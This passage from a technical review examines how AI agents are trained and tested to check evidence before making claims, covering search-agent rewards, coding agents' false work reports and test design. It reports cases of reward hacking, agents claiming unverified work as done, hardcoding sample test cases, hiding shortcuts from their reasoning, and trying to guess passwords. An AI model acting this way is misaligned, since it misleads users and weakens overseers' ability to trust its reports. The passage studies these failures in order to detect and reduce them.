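The version that rewarded only correctness and Information-Think faithfulness was the most accurate. It averaged 44.7% accuracy on seven question sets, compared with 43.1% for *Search-R1*. Information-Think faithfulness was also higher (69.7% versus 60.8%), as was Think-Answer faithfulness (86.9% versus 80.8%). The gain in Information-Think faithfulness may be partly artificial, because the small judge supplied both the training reward and the test scores.

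The researchers introduced the faithfulness reward gradually, after a full pass through the training data. When they applied it from the start, Information-Think faithfulness reached 76.6%, but accuracy was only 43.3%. They describe this as reward hacking, though the evidence is modest because accuracy was no lower than *Search-R1*'s. The result does suggest that an agent can improve its faithfulness score without answering better.

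An agent can also be faithful without having enough evidence. It could read an irrelevant page, correctly note that it doesn't help, write "I think the answer is Röntgen" and give that answer. It would probably pass all three tests. Think-Answer faithfulness is especially easy to satisfy, because the agent only has to write down its guess before giving it.

### Paying search agents to abstain

A search agent that finds nothing useful should be able to say so. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning (AWA-RL). A correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns an amount that depends on the question.

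To set that amount, they first measure how often a search agent trained without an abstention reward answers each question correctly. If this share is $p$, the starting reward for abstaining is

$$1 - p^{\gamma}$$

They raise any $p$ below 0.05 to 0.05. The "courage" factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, controls how willing the agent is to try answering. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the agent earns 0.02 for abstaining on a question it usually gets right ($p = 0.9$), 0.21 on a harder one ($p = 0.3$) and 0.45 on the hardest ($p = 0.05$).

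The reward for abstaining then depends on how often the agent abstains. Suppose the formula predicts that the agent should abstain on 20% of a batch of questions, but the agent abstains on 60%. The reward for abstaining on the question with $p = 0.3$ falls from 0.21 to about −0.39, which is lower than the reward for a wrong answer. If the agent abstains too rarely, the reward for abstaining rises.

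This adjustment helps keep the agent from learning to abstain on nearly every question. When Zhang and colleagues trained an agent from scratch with a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining, it abstained on 99.9% of questions and answered none correctly. GRPO's scaling probably contributed. If 15 of 16 rollouts are wrong and one abstains, the abstention has an advantage of about +3.9 whether it earns 0.05 or 1. An agent that has not yet learned to search will therefore quickly learn to abstain.

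To compare methods, the researchers introduced *RA-F1*, short for Reliability-Aware F1. It combines accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, with precision, the share of attempted answers that are correct:

$$\text{RA-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{accuracy}}{\text{precision} + \text{accuracy}}$$

The table shows results for agents that had already learned to search by training on 5,000 examples from a stronger model. The scores are averages over three sets of questions that each require several facts. The last column uses the losses from the earlier examples, 100 for a false claim and 20 for an abstention, and doesn't include a loss for searching.

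| Reward for abstaining | Accuracy | Abstentions | Precision | RA-F1 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% | 55.6% | 43.8 |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 70.8% | 56.1% | 26.1 |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 74.7% | 54.0% | 22.1 |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% | 58.5% | 31.7 |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 1$ | 45.8% | 38.3% | 73.8% | 56.1% | 23.6 |

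AWA-RL with $\gamma = 0.2$ has the best RA-F1. It raises precision by 10.3 points and lowers accuracy by only 2.3 points. But a fixed reward of 0.8 gives the lowest average loss. This is expected under the decision rule, because that reward sets the confidence threshold at 80%, which is the right threshold for these losses.

The two measures disagree because RA-F1 has a built-in assumption about how bad abstaining is compared with making a false claim. Replacing an answer with an abstention raises RA-F1 only if the answer's chance of being right is below half the current score, or about 29% here. That threshold suits cases where abstaining is about 70% as bad as making a false claim. A developer who worries more about false claims should use a different measure.

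AWA-RL also sets a different confidence threshold for each question. An agent that is 30% sure should answer a question it usually gets right, because abstaining earns only 0.02, but should abstain on one of the hardest questions, where abstaining earns 0.45. A false claim could do the same harm in both cases, so the decision rule doesn't justify the difference. The different thresholds help with training, because they keep the agent trying questions it can learn to answer. The test included no unanswerable questions, so the results don't show whether the agent would recognize one.

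A separate part of the reward comes closer to measuring whether the evidence is sufficient. The agent cites the documents behind its answer, and a judge counts how many of the known supporting facts those documents contain. Irrelevant or repeated citations reduce the reward, which discourages the agent from citing everything.

One test question asks what happened to the Curonians, a Baltic people, in the region where the racing team founder Erich Zakowski was born. The agent found that he was born in East Prussia, then read that the Curonians had merged with other Baltic tribes by the 16th century. That answer was plausible but wasn't specific to East Prussia. The agent searched again and found that the Soviet Union had expelled the Curonians who remained in East Prussia after the Second World War. Its final answer cited the passages for each step.

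### Letting the grader do the search

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses a reward that doesn't require the model being trained to search. The reward, called Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, uses a grader that compares the model's whole response with web pages. The researchers collect up to ten pages for each question before training. During training, a program selects the most relevant passages, and a second model looks for contradictions between them and the response. The response earns 1 if the second model finds none and 0 if it finds any.

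This encourages the model to drop doubtful claims, since any one of them could reduce the whole reward to 0. After training, the average number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

Training with an all-or-nothing reward cut the share of incorrect claims across two sets of long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%. A reward based on the share of supported claims lowered it almost as much, to 40.6%, but made the model less useful in general conversation. The model's score on AlpacaEval, where another model rates the answers, fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with this reward, compared with 53.9 for the all-or-nothing reward.

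The all-or-nothing reward has its own loopholes. When the penalty for moving away from the original model was too weak, the trained model gave very short, uninformative answers. Lucky guesses also pass, as do false claims about subjects that none of the pages mention. The method therefore teaches a model to be more careful when answering from memory, but it doesn't teach an agent to check its claims.

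### Comparing the four rewards

The table includes loopholes that the researchers observed and others that follow from how the rewards work:

| Method | What it rewards | What the developer needs | How an agent could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVB | Looking further while several answers are possible, and answering once the evidence is sufficient | A simulator with known rules | Takes steps that reveal nothing and never answers |
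| *Beyond Correctness* | Correct answers, and reasoning that uses the search results | Reference answers and a judge of faithfulness | Writes reasoning that satisfies the judge, or states a guess just before answering |
| AWA-RL | Correct answers, abstention on difficult questions, and citations that cover the known facts | Reference answers, the model's success rate on each question, and lists of supporting facts | Abstains on questions it could learn to answer |
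| Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward | Responses that the collected pages don't contradict | Relevant web pages and a model to compare them with the response | Says very little, or makes claims that the pages don't cover |

### What could replace the simulator on the open web?

One substitute is a list of the facts needed to answer each question. AWA-RL uses such lists to judge citations, and RoboQuest's evidence requirements work similarly. A developer could write questions from known web pages and count the evidence as sufficient once the agent has opened pages containing every fact on the list. On the live web, this would sometimes unfairly penalize an agent, which might find a different page that answers the question directly. A fixed collection of pages would reduce that problem.

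Another option is to give the agent's search results to a separate model and see whether it can work out the answer from them. That model might be able to answer without them, so the developer should also test it without the results, or use invented facts. The fictional company documents in *MosaicLeaks* would work, because no model could have learned their contents in training.

A developer could also have a judge decide whether the evidence supports the answer, and reward only answers that are both correct and supported. In the earlier group of two searches, one lucky guess and one wrong guess, the lucky guess would then earn 0, and its advantage would fall from +0.58 to −1. The judge doesn't have to be perfect. If it accepted 12% of unsupported answers and rejected 12% of supported ones, a guess with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.06 on average, while a supported answer with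 a 95% chance would earn about 0.84. The greater danger is that the agent learns which kinds of unsupported answers the judge tends to accept.

All these substitutes need an adjustment for what the model already knows. The agents in the cups task start with no information, so they always have to look. An agent that had to find evidence for every claim would search even for the capital of France. To avoid this, the developer could start the posterior from an estimate of how reliable the model's memory is. If the agent needs to be 95% sure, it can answer at once when its memory is 99% reliable on a question. When its memory is 90% reliable, one good source that agrees is enough. With two possible answers and an independent source that is right 98% of the time, agreement raises the probability to about 99.8%. Sin and colleagues did not test such a version, and it would work only as well as the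 reliability estimate, which can be badly wrong for facts that have changed since training.

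## Checking code and reporting what was tested

A coding agent's claims about its own work are easier to judge than its claims about the world, because a log records each command it ran and the output. If the agent writes that the tests pass, anyone with the log can see whether it ran them. In June 2026, Anthropic published a review of 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Claude Mythos 5, a model it released only to selected partners. Claude searched the transcripts for clear problems, including mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. Three kinds of problem involved claims without enough evidence:

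| Problem | Sessions | Share of 886 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
| The agent reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% |
| The agent invented important details it had never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

In one of the 16 sessions, a user asked the agent to rebuild a revenue report. The agent checked the code without running it, confirmed that the steps of the workflow connected properly, and simulated the permission rules. It should also have run the workflow. Instead, it told the user that the change was "verified end-to-end". The user immediately ran the workflow, and it failed.

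In another session, the agent reported that a new software release looked healthy because it had found no errors, but it had searched for only one type. About 77,000 errors of another type had built up in the meantime. In a third case, the agent reported a security problem with stored passwords and keys after opening a test session and doing nothing in it. When the user asked for proof, the agent checked the session's record and found it empty.

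These counts are approximate because a model identified the problems, and it could easily have missed false claims that nobody challenged. Many of the 886 sessions may also have contained no claim about testing, in which case the error rate among those that did would be higher.

### False reports in controlled tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test for misleading statements in a model's final reply on coding tasks, such as a false report that the model has verified something or still has work running in the background. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

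In the other test, the model gets a task that would normally need a search, but the search tool doesn't work. The model fails if its final message doesn't mention this. Sol's failure rate was ten times Astra's. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to elicit dishonesty, and ran both tests without the standard instructions its products use to discourage dishonesty. The results are therefore better evidence of improvement between models than of how often users receive false reports.

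In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked for false reports in longer projects. They asked five models to build new AI agents, add features to existing ones or improve an agent's score on a benchmark. They compared the models' final reports with the records of what the models had done, the software they had delivered and the feedback they had received. The records contradicted 6 of the 42 final reports on new agents and 3 of the 19 on benchmark improvements, or about 15% of the two groups combined.

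All nine false reports described the work as complete. The records did not contradict any report of partial failure. There are too few cases to prove that such reports are always accurate, but the results suggest that a reviewer with limited time should start with the reports of completed work.

The agents that the models delivered also made false reports. Models successfully delivered changes to 33 existing agents, and 13 of those agents reported results that contradicted their own logs or saved data. One documentation agent left four of its five required types of output empty in every test, yet reported each run as complete. A user could therefore receive false reports from both the model that built an agent and the agent itself.

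Models also tended to test on too few examples. They were allowed to try each new agent on two sample cases before the researchers tested it on six others. In 11 projects, the new agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the sample cases, but these agents averaged 9.9 on the other six. One model had written the two sample cases into its code.

Wang and colleagues also tried telling a model to write extra test cases and run its agent from start to finish. Over three attempts per task, the average score rose from 39.2 to 48.9 on a PDF translation task and from 29.6 to 31.2 on a task that produced slides. Both gains were within the normal variation between attempts. Telling a model to test more may therefore do little, and it can make models that already check their work check too much.

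### False claims in real work reports

Developers also receive false reports in ordinary work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They compared each report with the conversation and tool records before it, and called a claim unfaithful if it contradicted the records or went beyond what the records established. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%), and three or more in 57.

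This rate is much higher than Anthropic's and *AgentSWE*'s, mainly because the researchers counted different things. Anthropic counted sessions with a clear problem, *AgentSWE* counted reports of completion that the records contradicted, and Yang and colleagues counted any unsupported claim in a report, however minor. The models and tasks also differed. The SWE-chat sample comes from developers who chose to publish their logs, so it may not represent work inside companies.

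To see what kinds of errors agents make, the researchers separately examined 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported:

| Kind of error | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent sent its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done". |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent added four to-do files to the existing six and reported a total of 14. |
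| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a lack of sound without testing it separately. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a new fix was running properly, based on a health check of the old version. |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims fit more than one category. These percentages describe errors that users noticed, and errors that are harder to notice may follow a different pattern.

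Dealing with a false report took on average 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of agent time, though half the cases took less than 5.6 minutes. By that average, a one-minute check would save time if it prevented such a problem more than about 8% of the time. The true break-even rate is probably higher, because the agent spent some of those minutes finishing work it would have had to do anyway.

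Yang and colleagues also built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra, with instructions based on the error categories above, to compare each claim in a report with the log. It found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked Astra to find unfaithful claims, the figures were 59.7% and 78.8%. Together, these results imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful.

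The detector was sometimes too strict. One agent ran a standard installation command and reported that the command had created a file, as it normally does. The detector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. An agent trained with this detector as a reward might learn to make needless checks like this.

### Narrow checks reported as broad ones

In many of these cases the agent did run a check, and the result was real. The error was to report more than the check could establish:

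| What the agent checked | What the result established | What the agent reported |
|---|---|---|
| The structure and permissions of a revenue workflow | The parts fit together | The workflow was "verified end-to-end" |
| One type of error after a release | That error had not occurred | The release was healthy |
| A plugin's start-up, using a stand-in for the real program | The plugin could start in isolation | The plugin should start normally in the real program |
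| One line of output from a code-style checker | The checker had examined 236 files | The code was "all clean" |
| 225 tests, before sending the code to the wrong place | The code passed those tests | The whole task was "done" |

This kind of error is easy to miss because the agent can truthfully say it ran tests, and a reviewer will find them in the log. To catch the error, the reviewer has to ask whether the test would have failed if the claim were false.

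*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) gives a detailed example from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Programs often hold output in memory before sending it, and calling `flush()` sends it immediately. In one part of Django, calling `flush()` had no effect. The project's test for the fix wrote some text, called `flush()`, wrote more text and then checked whether a flush had happened at any point.

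Qwen3-Coder-30B changed the code so that every write caused a flush, but it left `flush()` itself broken. The test passed because the writes had caused the flushes it checked for. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes and then called `flush()`, nothing happened. The change also caused a new error with outputs that can accept text but can't flush. A second model, Devstral Small 2, repaired the function correctly and also passed the original test.

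As with a search for counter-evidence, a passing test is reassuring only if a wrong repair would probably have failed it. Running more of a project's existing tests is often an easy way to strengthen the check. In another of Gao's examples, both models made the same change to pytest, a Python testing tool. The change passed the two tests they had been given, and both models reported the problem as fixed, but the project's wider test suite would have caught an error in the change.

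An agent also has to notice when a test hasn't run, because the absence of a failure is evidence only if the test ran. Devstral once introduced an error that stopped Django's test program from starting, so neither of the requested tests ran. It still reported that it had fixed the problem.

These are case studies from 118 repair attempts on 31 tasks, using two fairly small models, so they don't show how common such errors are. In a separate experiment on how well models report test results, Gao gave two models the records of 16 checks, some of them incomplete, and asked for a verdict on each check and an account of the evidence. All 122 usable responses gave the correct verdict, so grading only the verdict would have missed the errors in 27 of them. Of those 27, 16 misreported the facts and 11 claimed more than the evidence allowed.

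### A report that matches the evidence

A good report lets the reader see how far the testing went. Suppose an agent has replaced `numpy.trapz` in a user's project and run the project's unit tests, which test small parts of the code separately. It could write:

> In commit 7c41e2, I replaced `numpy.trapz` with `numpy.trapezoid` in three files. All 48 unit tests passed with Python 3.13 and NumPy 2.4.0. I have not run the nightly data import, which also uses this function.

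The commit number identifies the exact version of the code, so the reader can tell whether it has changed since the test. The Python and NumPy versions give the conditions of the test. The last sentence keeps the reader from assuming that the 48 tests covered the whole project, and names a check the agent could still make. If the import takes a minute and can't damage any data, the agent should probably run it before sending the report.

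An agent can also say too little about what it has established. Here are three reports that it could write from the same log:

| Report | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated | "Your project now works with NumPy 2.4.0." | This includes the data import, which the agent never ran. |
| Supported | "All 48 unit tests passed with NumPy 2.4.0. I have not run the data import." | None |
| Too cautious | "I changed some files, but I can't be sure that anything works." | This leaves out the 48 passing tests. |

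Yang and colleagues propose testing whether a grader can tell such reports apart. The grader should give all three the same score for coding, since the work is identical, but different scores for reporting. A grader that only penalizes false claims would give the cautious report full marks, which could teach an agent to leave out useful results. The researchers have not yet tested whether better reports change developers' decisions.

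### Reminding an agent what it has seen

A reminder during the task might also reduce false reports. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents repair tasks that the agents couldn't finish without help, for example because they lacked permission to edit the files. In one experiment, Qwen3-Coder-30B attempted 102 tasks with each of five obstacles, for a total of 510 runs with reminders available and 510 without. When the log contained clear signs of certain obstacles, the software sent a reminder that listed the evidence and prompted the agent to consider what work was still possible. If the agent asked for help, a script removed the obstacle and the agent continued.

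An AI reviewer then looked for runs where the agent marked its work as verified without running a relevant test after its last change. Such a claim counted as unsupported even if the repair was correct.

| Number of runs out of 510 | Without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported verification claim before any help | 13 | 5 |
| Agent received help and continued | 83 | 217 |
| Unsupported verification claim at any point | 22 | 32 |
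| Correct repair by the end | 39 | 111 |

The reminders seemed to work at first, with unsupported claims falling from 13 to 5. A difference that large would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time. But over the whole run, unsupported claims rose from 22 to 32, which could easily be chance ($p = 0.156$).

The early fall occurred partly because more agents asked for help instead of saying they had finished. Once those agents could continue, they had another chance to make a false claim. After receiving help, 9 of the 83 agents without reminders (11%) made an unsupported claim, compared with 27 of the 217 with reminders (12%), so the reminders apparently did not make agents more careful when they reported success. The reminders did help with the repairs, as the number of correct ones nearly tripled.

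These reminders were about obstacles. Asking the agent, just before its final report, which test it ran after its last change would address false verification claims more directly. The software could also compare the times of the last edit and the last test, and reject the word "verified" if the edit came later. It would still need another way to judge whether the test was relevant.

Agents were better at describing obstacles than their own work. In another part of the study, eight models wrote requests for human help, and GPT-5.6 Terra rated 3,149 of them. Nearly all fully described the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had done, what remained and what it had tested. A form with separate spaces for those last three items would make omissions easier to spot.

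### When penalties teach silence

Penalizing agents for admitting that they skipped a test could lead to more false reports. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed in its reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. The paper gives this as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

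That accident involved the model's reasoning, but a penalty on final reports could create the same incentive. Suppose four rollouts produce the same correct code, and the developer wants to discourage skipping the tests. One possible grader reads only the report and subtracts 0.5 if the agent admits to skipping them. Another also reads the log. It subtracts 0.5 for skipping the tests, another 0.25 if the report doesn't mention this, or another 0.5 if the report claims that they passed. The advantages under GRPO are:

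| What the agent does | Reward from report only | Advantage | Reward from log and report | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests and reports the result | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1.52 |
| Skips the tests and says so | 0.5 | −1.73 | 0.5 | +0.17 |
| Skips the tests and doesn't mention them | 1 | +0.58 | 0.25 | −0.51 |
| Skips the tests and claims they passed | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −1.18 |

A grader that reads only the report can penalize skipped tests only when the agent admits to skipping them, so it discourages honesty rather than skipping. If the grader also reads the log, it can apply the same penalty whether or not the agent admits it, so the agent gains nothing by hiding the fact and may lower its score.

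Agents may also behave better when they have an acceptable way to say that they are stuck. When Chen and colleagues gave eight models a tool for requesting human help, the share of blocked runs that used up all 80 steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The share in which the agent tried something unsafe, such as guessing a password, after seeing enough evidence that it was stuck fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Part of this second fall may be because shorter runs gave the agents less time to try anything unsafe.

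Developers also have a harder time measuring a model's behaviour when its reasoning reveals less. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. In simulated coding work, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour, but OpenAI based those flags on the reasoning, so some of the decrease could come from what Astra leaves out. This matters less for the tests of false reports and broken search, which are based on the final message.

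An agent could still satisfy a grader that reads the log by running one trivial test and truthfully reporting that it passed, or by using a test, like the one in Django, that a wrong repair can pass. To discourage this, a developer can keep some tests hidden from the agent and lower the reward when they fail on something the agent said worked. An agent that accurately described a narrow test would keep its full score for honesty, but should still lose marks for faulty code.

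## Testing whether an agent checks when it should

A high training reward doesn't prove that an agent checks at the right times, because the agent may have found a way to exploit the reward. Developers need a separate test, but most tests of factual accuracy measure something else. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) presents a corrected set of 1,000 questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA for testing models without tools. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a similar set whose answers all appear in Wikipedia, which is probably in most models' training data.

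A model without tools can't check anything, so its score on these tests depends on what it remembers and how often it abstains. Suppose two agents each know half the answers and guess the rest. With a search tool, one would look up the answers it didn't know, while the other would still guess. Without the tool, they get the same score. Turning search on doesn't solve the problem, because an accuracy score doesn't penalize needless searches. Memory tests are still useful for finding which questions a model needs to check.

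### Building the test

A test of checking has five steps:

1. Choose questions of which some need a check and some don't.
2. Find out which of them this particular model needs to check.
3. Fix the tools, the instructions and the prices.
4. Let the agent decide for itself, several times per question, and log every call.
5. Score truth, support, missed checks, needless checks and cost separately.

As with training questions, the two groups should look alike. For factual questions, a developer could ask for the birth years of both famous and obscure people. For claims about the agent's own work, half the tasks could begin with a test run that is still valid and half with one from before the last edit. The agent should rerun the tests only in the tasks where the earlier run is out of date.

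A question's apparent difficulty is a poor basis for labeling whether a model needs a tool to answer it. Sun and colleagues wrote tasks at three levels of difficulty, such as giving the number of days in April or finding a free hour among 15 meetings, and had six models attempt them without tools. On average, the models solved 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones. But Qwen3-1.7B solved only 37.0% of the easy tasks, while Qwen3-32B solved 69.1% of the medium ones. The smaller model may therefore need a calculator for a task that the larger one can do without it.

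To label the questions, the developer can run each one several times with the tool turned off and several times with the tool required. The shares of correct answers are estimates of $p$ and $q$. Under the decision rule, with $L = 100$, $c = 2$ and an agent that has to answer, a check is worthwhile if it raises accuracy by more than two percentage points. Ten runs are far too few to measure a difference that small. A model that is right in all ten could still be wrong up to 26% of the time, and showing that its error rate is below 2% would take about 150 correct runs in a row.

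Using groups of similar questions takes less compute. Ten runs on each of 100 questions give 1,000 results, enough to estimate the group's average error rate fairly well. The developer can then leave out the borderline questions and keep one group that the model nearly always answers correctly and one that it often gets wrong. The runs used to choose the questions shouldn't count towards the final scores, because some questions will have got into each group by luck.

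A tool can affect an agent's results even when the agent doesn't use it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) uses 500 pairs of questions in ten subjects to study cases where a related tool is available but unnecessary. Models that could answer the questions when they had no tool sometimes declined to answer when they had one. Adding one sentence of instructions raised the share of questions they answered by up to 45.6 percentage points, but they then used the tool less on some questions that required it. If a test counted only needless calls, an agent that made no call and gave no answer would get a perfect score.

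The wording of the instructions also affects the results. When Sun and colleagues told the six models that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly, the models made 0.55 fewer calls per easy task and 0.35 fewer per hard task. Accuracy fell by 6.3 points on the easy tasks and 11.1 points on the hard ones. Two agents are therefore comparable only if they receive the same instructions. Developers can also repeat the test with another search provider. Wu and colleagues did this with three alternatives to Google and got consistent results.

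The log should record the arguments, result and time of every call, including failed ones. When Sun and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting, its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. It often wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid call. Without a record of such attempts, a developer might conclude that the model was overconfident, when the real problem was that it couldn't call the tool correctly.

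The scores can then come from the log and the labels:

| Score | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Truth | The share of claims that match the reference answer, with abstentions counted separately |
| Support | The share of claims that the logged results establish, or that the model reliably gets right from memory |
| Missed checks | The share of questions needing a check on which the agent made none before answering |
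| Needless checks | The share of questions not needing a check on which the agent made one anyway |
| Cost | Fees, tokens and delay, plus the harm from false claims |

It also helps to repeat part of the test with a broken search tool, as OpenAI does, to see whether the agent admits that it couldn't check.

Missed and needless checks need separate scores because their total can be misleading. Cheng, Fan and colleagues recorded when four models called a calculator for arithmetic or a search tool for TruthfulQA. Their counts give these rates:

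| Model | Arithmetic, missed | Arithmetic, needless | TruthfulQA, missed | TruthfulQA, needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24% | 45% | 68% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70% | 15% | 60% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 14% | 57% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75% | 31% | 74% | 17% |

On arithmetic, Qwen3-4B skipped 70% of the checks it needed. It made the wrong choice about using a calculator on 26.5% of questions, compared with about 42% for Qwen3-8B, but its total is low only because most of the questions didn't require one. The missed checks probably did less harm than these rates suggest, since the researchers counted a tool as necessary if the model failed even one run in ten.

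### Comparing two agents

Which agent is better also depends on how much loss each check adds. Suppose a test has 100 questions that need a check and 100 that don't. Agent A checks 90 of the first group and 40 of the second, while agent B checks all 200. Checks always succeed, and skipping a needed check adds a loss of 50 on average, as it would if memory were right half the time and a false claim added a loss of 100.

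| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Checks made | 130 | 200 |
| Missed checks | 10 | 0 |
| Needless checks | 40 | 100 |
| Total cost at 2 per check | 260 + 500 = 760 | 400 |
| Total cost at 10 per check | 1,300 + 500 = 1,800 | 2,000 |

If each check adds a penalty of $c$, A's total penalty is $500 + 130c$ and B's is $200c$. B is therefore better when $c$ is 2, A is better when $c$ is 10, and they are equal when $c$ is about 7.1. A perfect agent would make only the 100 necessary checks, for a total of 200 when $c$ is 2 and 1,000 when $c$ is 10.

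An accuracy score would always rank B first, since B gets everything right and A gets about five questions wrong. A score that weighted the two groups equally would always favour A, which makes the right choice on 75% of the questions, against 50% for B. Tokens Per Correctness and RA-F1 build in similar assumptions. Publishing the separate counts lets each developer decide how to weight them.

The comparison also depends on how many questions need a check. Half do in this test, but the share in everyday use may be much lower. If it were 10%, A would make 90 checks per 200 questions and miss two that were needed. With checks at 2 each, A's total would be 280, including the misses, and B's would still be 400. At that rate, A has the lower total whenever fewer than one question in five needs a check.

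A hundred questions per group may also be too few. If A misses 10 of 100 checks, its long-run miss rate could plausibly be from 5% to 18%. At 2 per check, A's total would be between 520 and about 1,140, so B is clearly better. At 10 per check, A's total would be between 1,600 and 2,120. B's total of 2,000 falls within that range, so the results don't show which agent is better.

### Two worlds that look the same

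Bronder, in the August 2026 study mentioned at the start, found a way to detect unsupported claims without grading the answers. He gave a model a table of five candidates and a rule for deciding which qualified. One value was missing, and a single tool call could supply it. In the instructions, he told the model that a missing value was unknown rather than false, prohibited guessing and specified exactly where to look.

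In one task, a candidate needed three "yes" values to qualify. Lucas had all three, while Emma had two and a missing value. The model had to name the only qualifying candidate or say that the answer was not established. Each prompt had two hidden versions, or worlds, that looked identical to the model:

| Emma's missing value | Correct answer | The answer "Lucas" without a check |
|---|---|---|
| No | Lucas | True but unsupported |
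| Yes | Not established, because both qualify | False and unsupported |

A program tried every possible value for the missing information. If the correct answer depended on the value, the evidence so far was insufficient and any definite answer was unsupported. The program didn't use the true value, so a lucky guess counted as unsupported, just as a wrong one did.

Qwen3-32B answered each of 256 prompts twice. Of its 512 responses, 469 included a tool call and 33 (6.4%) included an unsupported claim. In the task with Lucas and Emma, its reasoning included the point that a "yes" for Emma would produce two qualifying candidates. The model then excluded Emma because nobody had confirmed the value, and answered "Lucas".

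The 33 claims came from 31 prompts, and 29 of those prompts led to an unsupported claim in only one of their two runs. Running each prompt once would have found only about half of the claims, so every prompt is worth repeating, even when the aim is only to find where an agent fails.

Gemma 4, a Google model with 31 billion parameters, called the tool in all 512 responses and made no unsupported claims. With that sample size, its true rate of unsupported claims could be as high as about 0.6%. Every prompt required a check, so the result doesn't show whether Gemma recognizes missing evidence or always calls the tool, as agent B does. Bronder proposes testing this by giving Gemma tables with nothing missing.

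Bronder then returned to each of Qwen's 33 unsupported claims, restored the conversation exactly and added one of three tool results:

| Result added | What Qwen did |
|---|---|
| Evidence against its answer | Withdrew the answer in 33 of 33 cases |
| Evidence for its answer | Kept the answer in 33 of 33 cases |
| A reply that didn't give the missing value | Kept the answer in 33 of 33 cases |

The three results had the same format and length and differed only in a one-character code, which the prompt explained. Bronder changed the meanings of the codes between prompts so that Qwen could not succeed by always withdrawing its answer when it saw a particular letter. So the evidence caused the corrections, not the extra turn. This fits with Sin and colleagues' finding that rejecting an agent's first answer and asking it to reconsider helped little on most tasks.

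### The automatic rule

In a separate experiment, Bronder used the same program to correct Qwen while it worked. The rule had three steps:

1. Wait for the model's final answer.
2. If the answer is definite, check whether the missing value could change it.
3. If it could, fetch the value and let the model answer again.

There were 64 tasks with a missing value. Qwen looked up the value in 41 of them and said the answer was not established in two. In the other 21, it made unsupported claims, 10 of them wrong and 11 correct by luck. The rule added 21 checks. Qwen corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 correct ones, so its accuracy rose from 54 of 64 to 64 of 64, and every answer was supported.

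The rule led to 21 checks. Eleven confirmed guesses that happened to be right, and the other ten prevented false claims. With a loss of 2 for each check and 100 for each false claim, the checks added 42 in losses and prevented 1,000.

This is a small study by one independent researcher, using two model setups and two kinds of artificial table. Bronder had not released the data publicly, and he ran Gemma with settings chosen for Qwen rather than those Google recommends. Qwen made unsupported claims in a third of the tasks in this experiment, about five times its rate in the larger one, so the rate seems to depend heavily on the details of the setup. Every correction changed a definite answer to "not established". Bronder didn't test whether a model that had wrongly abstained would give an answer after seeing new evidence.

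He also didn't measure needless checks. The experiment included 32 tables with nothing missing, and Qwen answered all of them correctly. But in 30 of these cases he supplied redundant evidence to see whether it would confuse the model, so the results don't show how often such a rule would call for a needless check in ordinary work.

### When a rule can replace training

A rule like this can replace training when software can identify the claim, work out what evidence it requires, see whether the log contains that evidence and make the missing call. Bronder's tasks met all these conditions by design. Other claims meet only some of them:

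| Claim | Can software tell that a check is missing? |
|---|---|
| "The tests pass" | Usually, by looking for a test run after the last edit |
| "This customer's account is active" | Yes, if the agent never queried the account |
| "`numpy.trapz` works in your version of NumPy" | Partly. It can require the release notes but can't easily tell whether the agent understood them. |
| "She was born in 1912" | Not from the log, which doesn't show whether the model's memory is reliable |
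| "The red cylinder is under cup 4" | Not unless the software can interpret the images |

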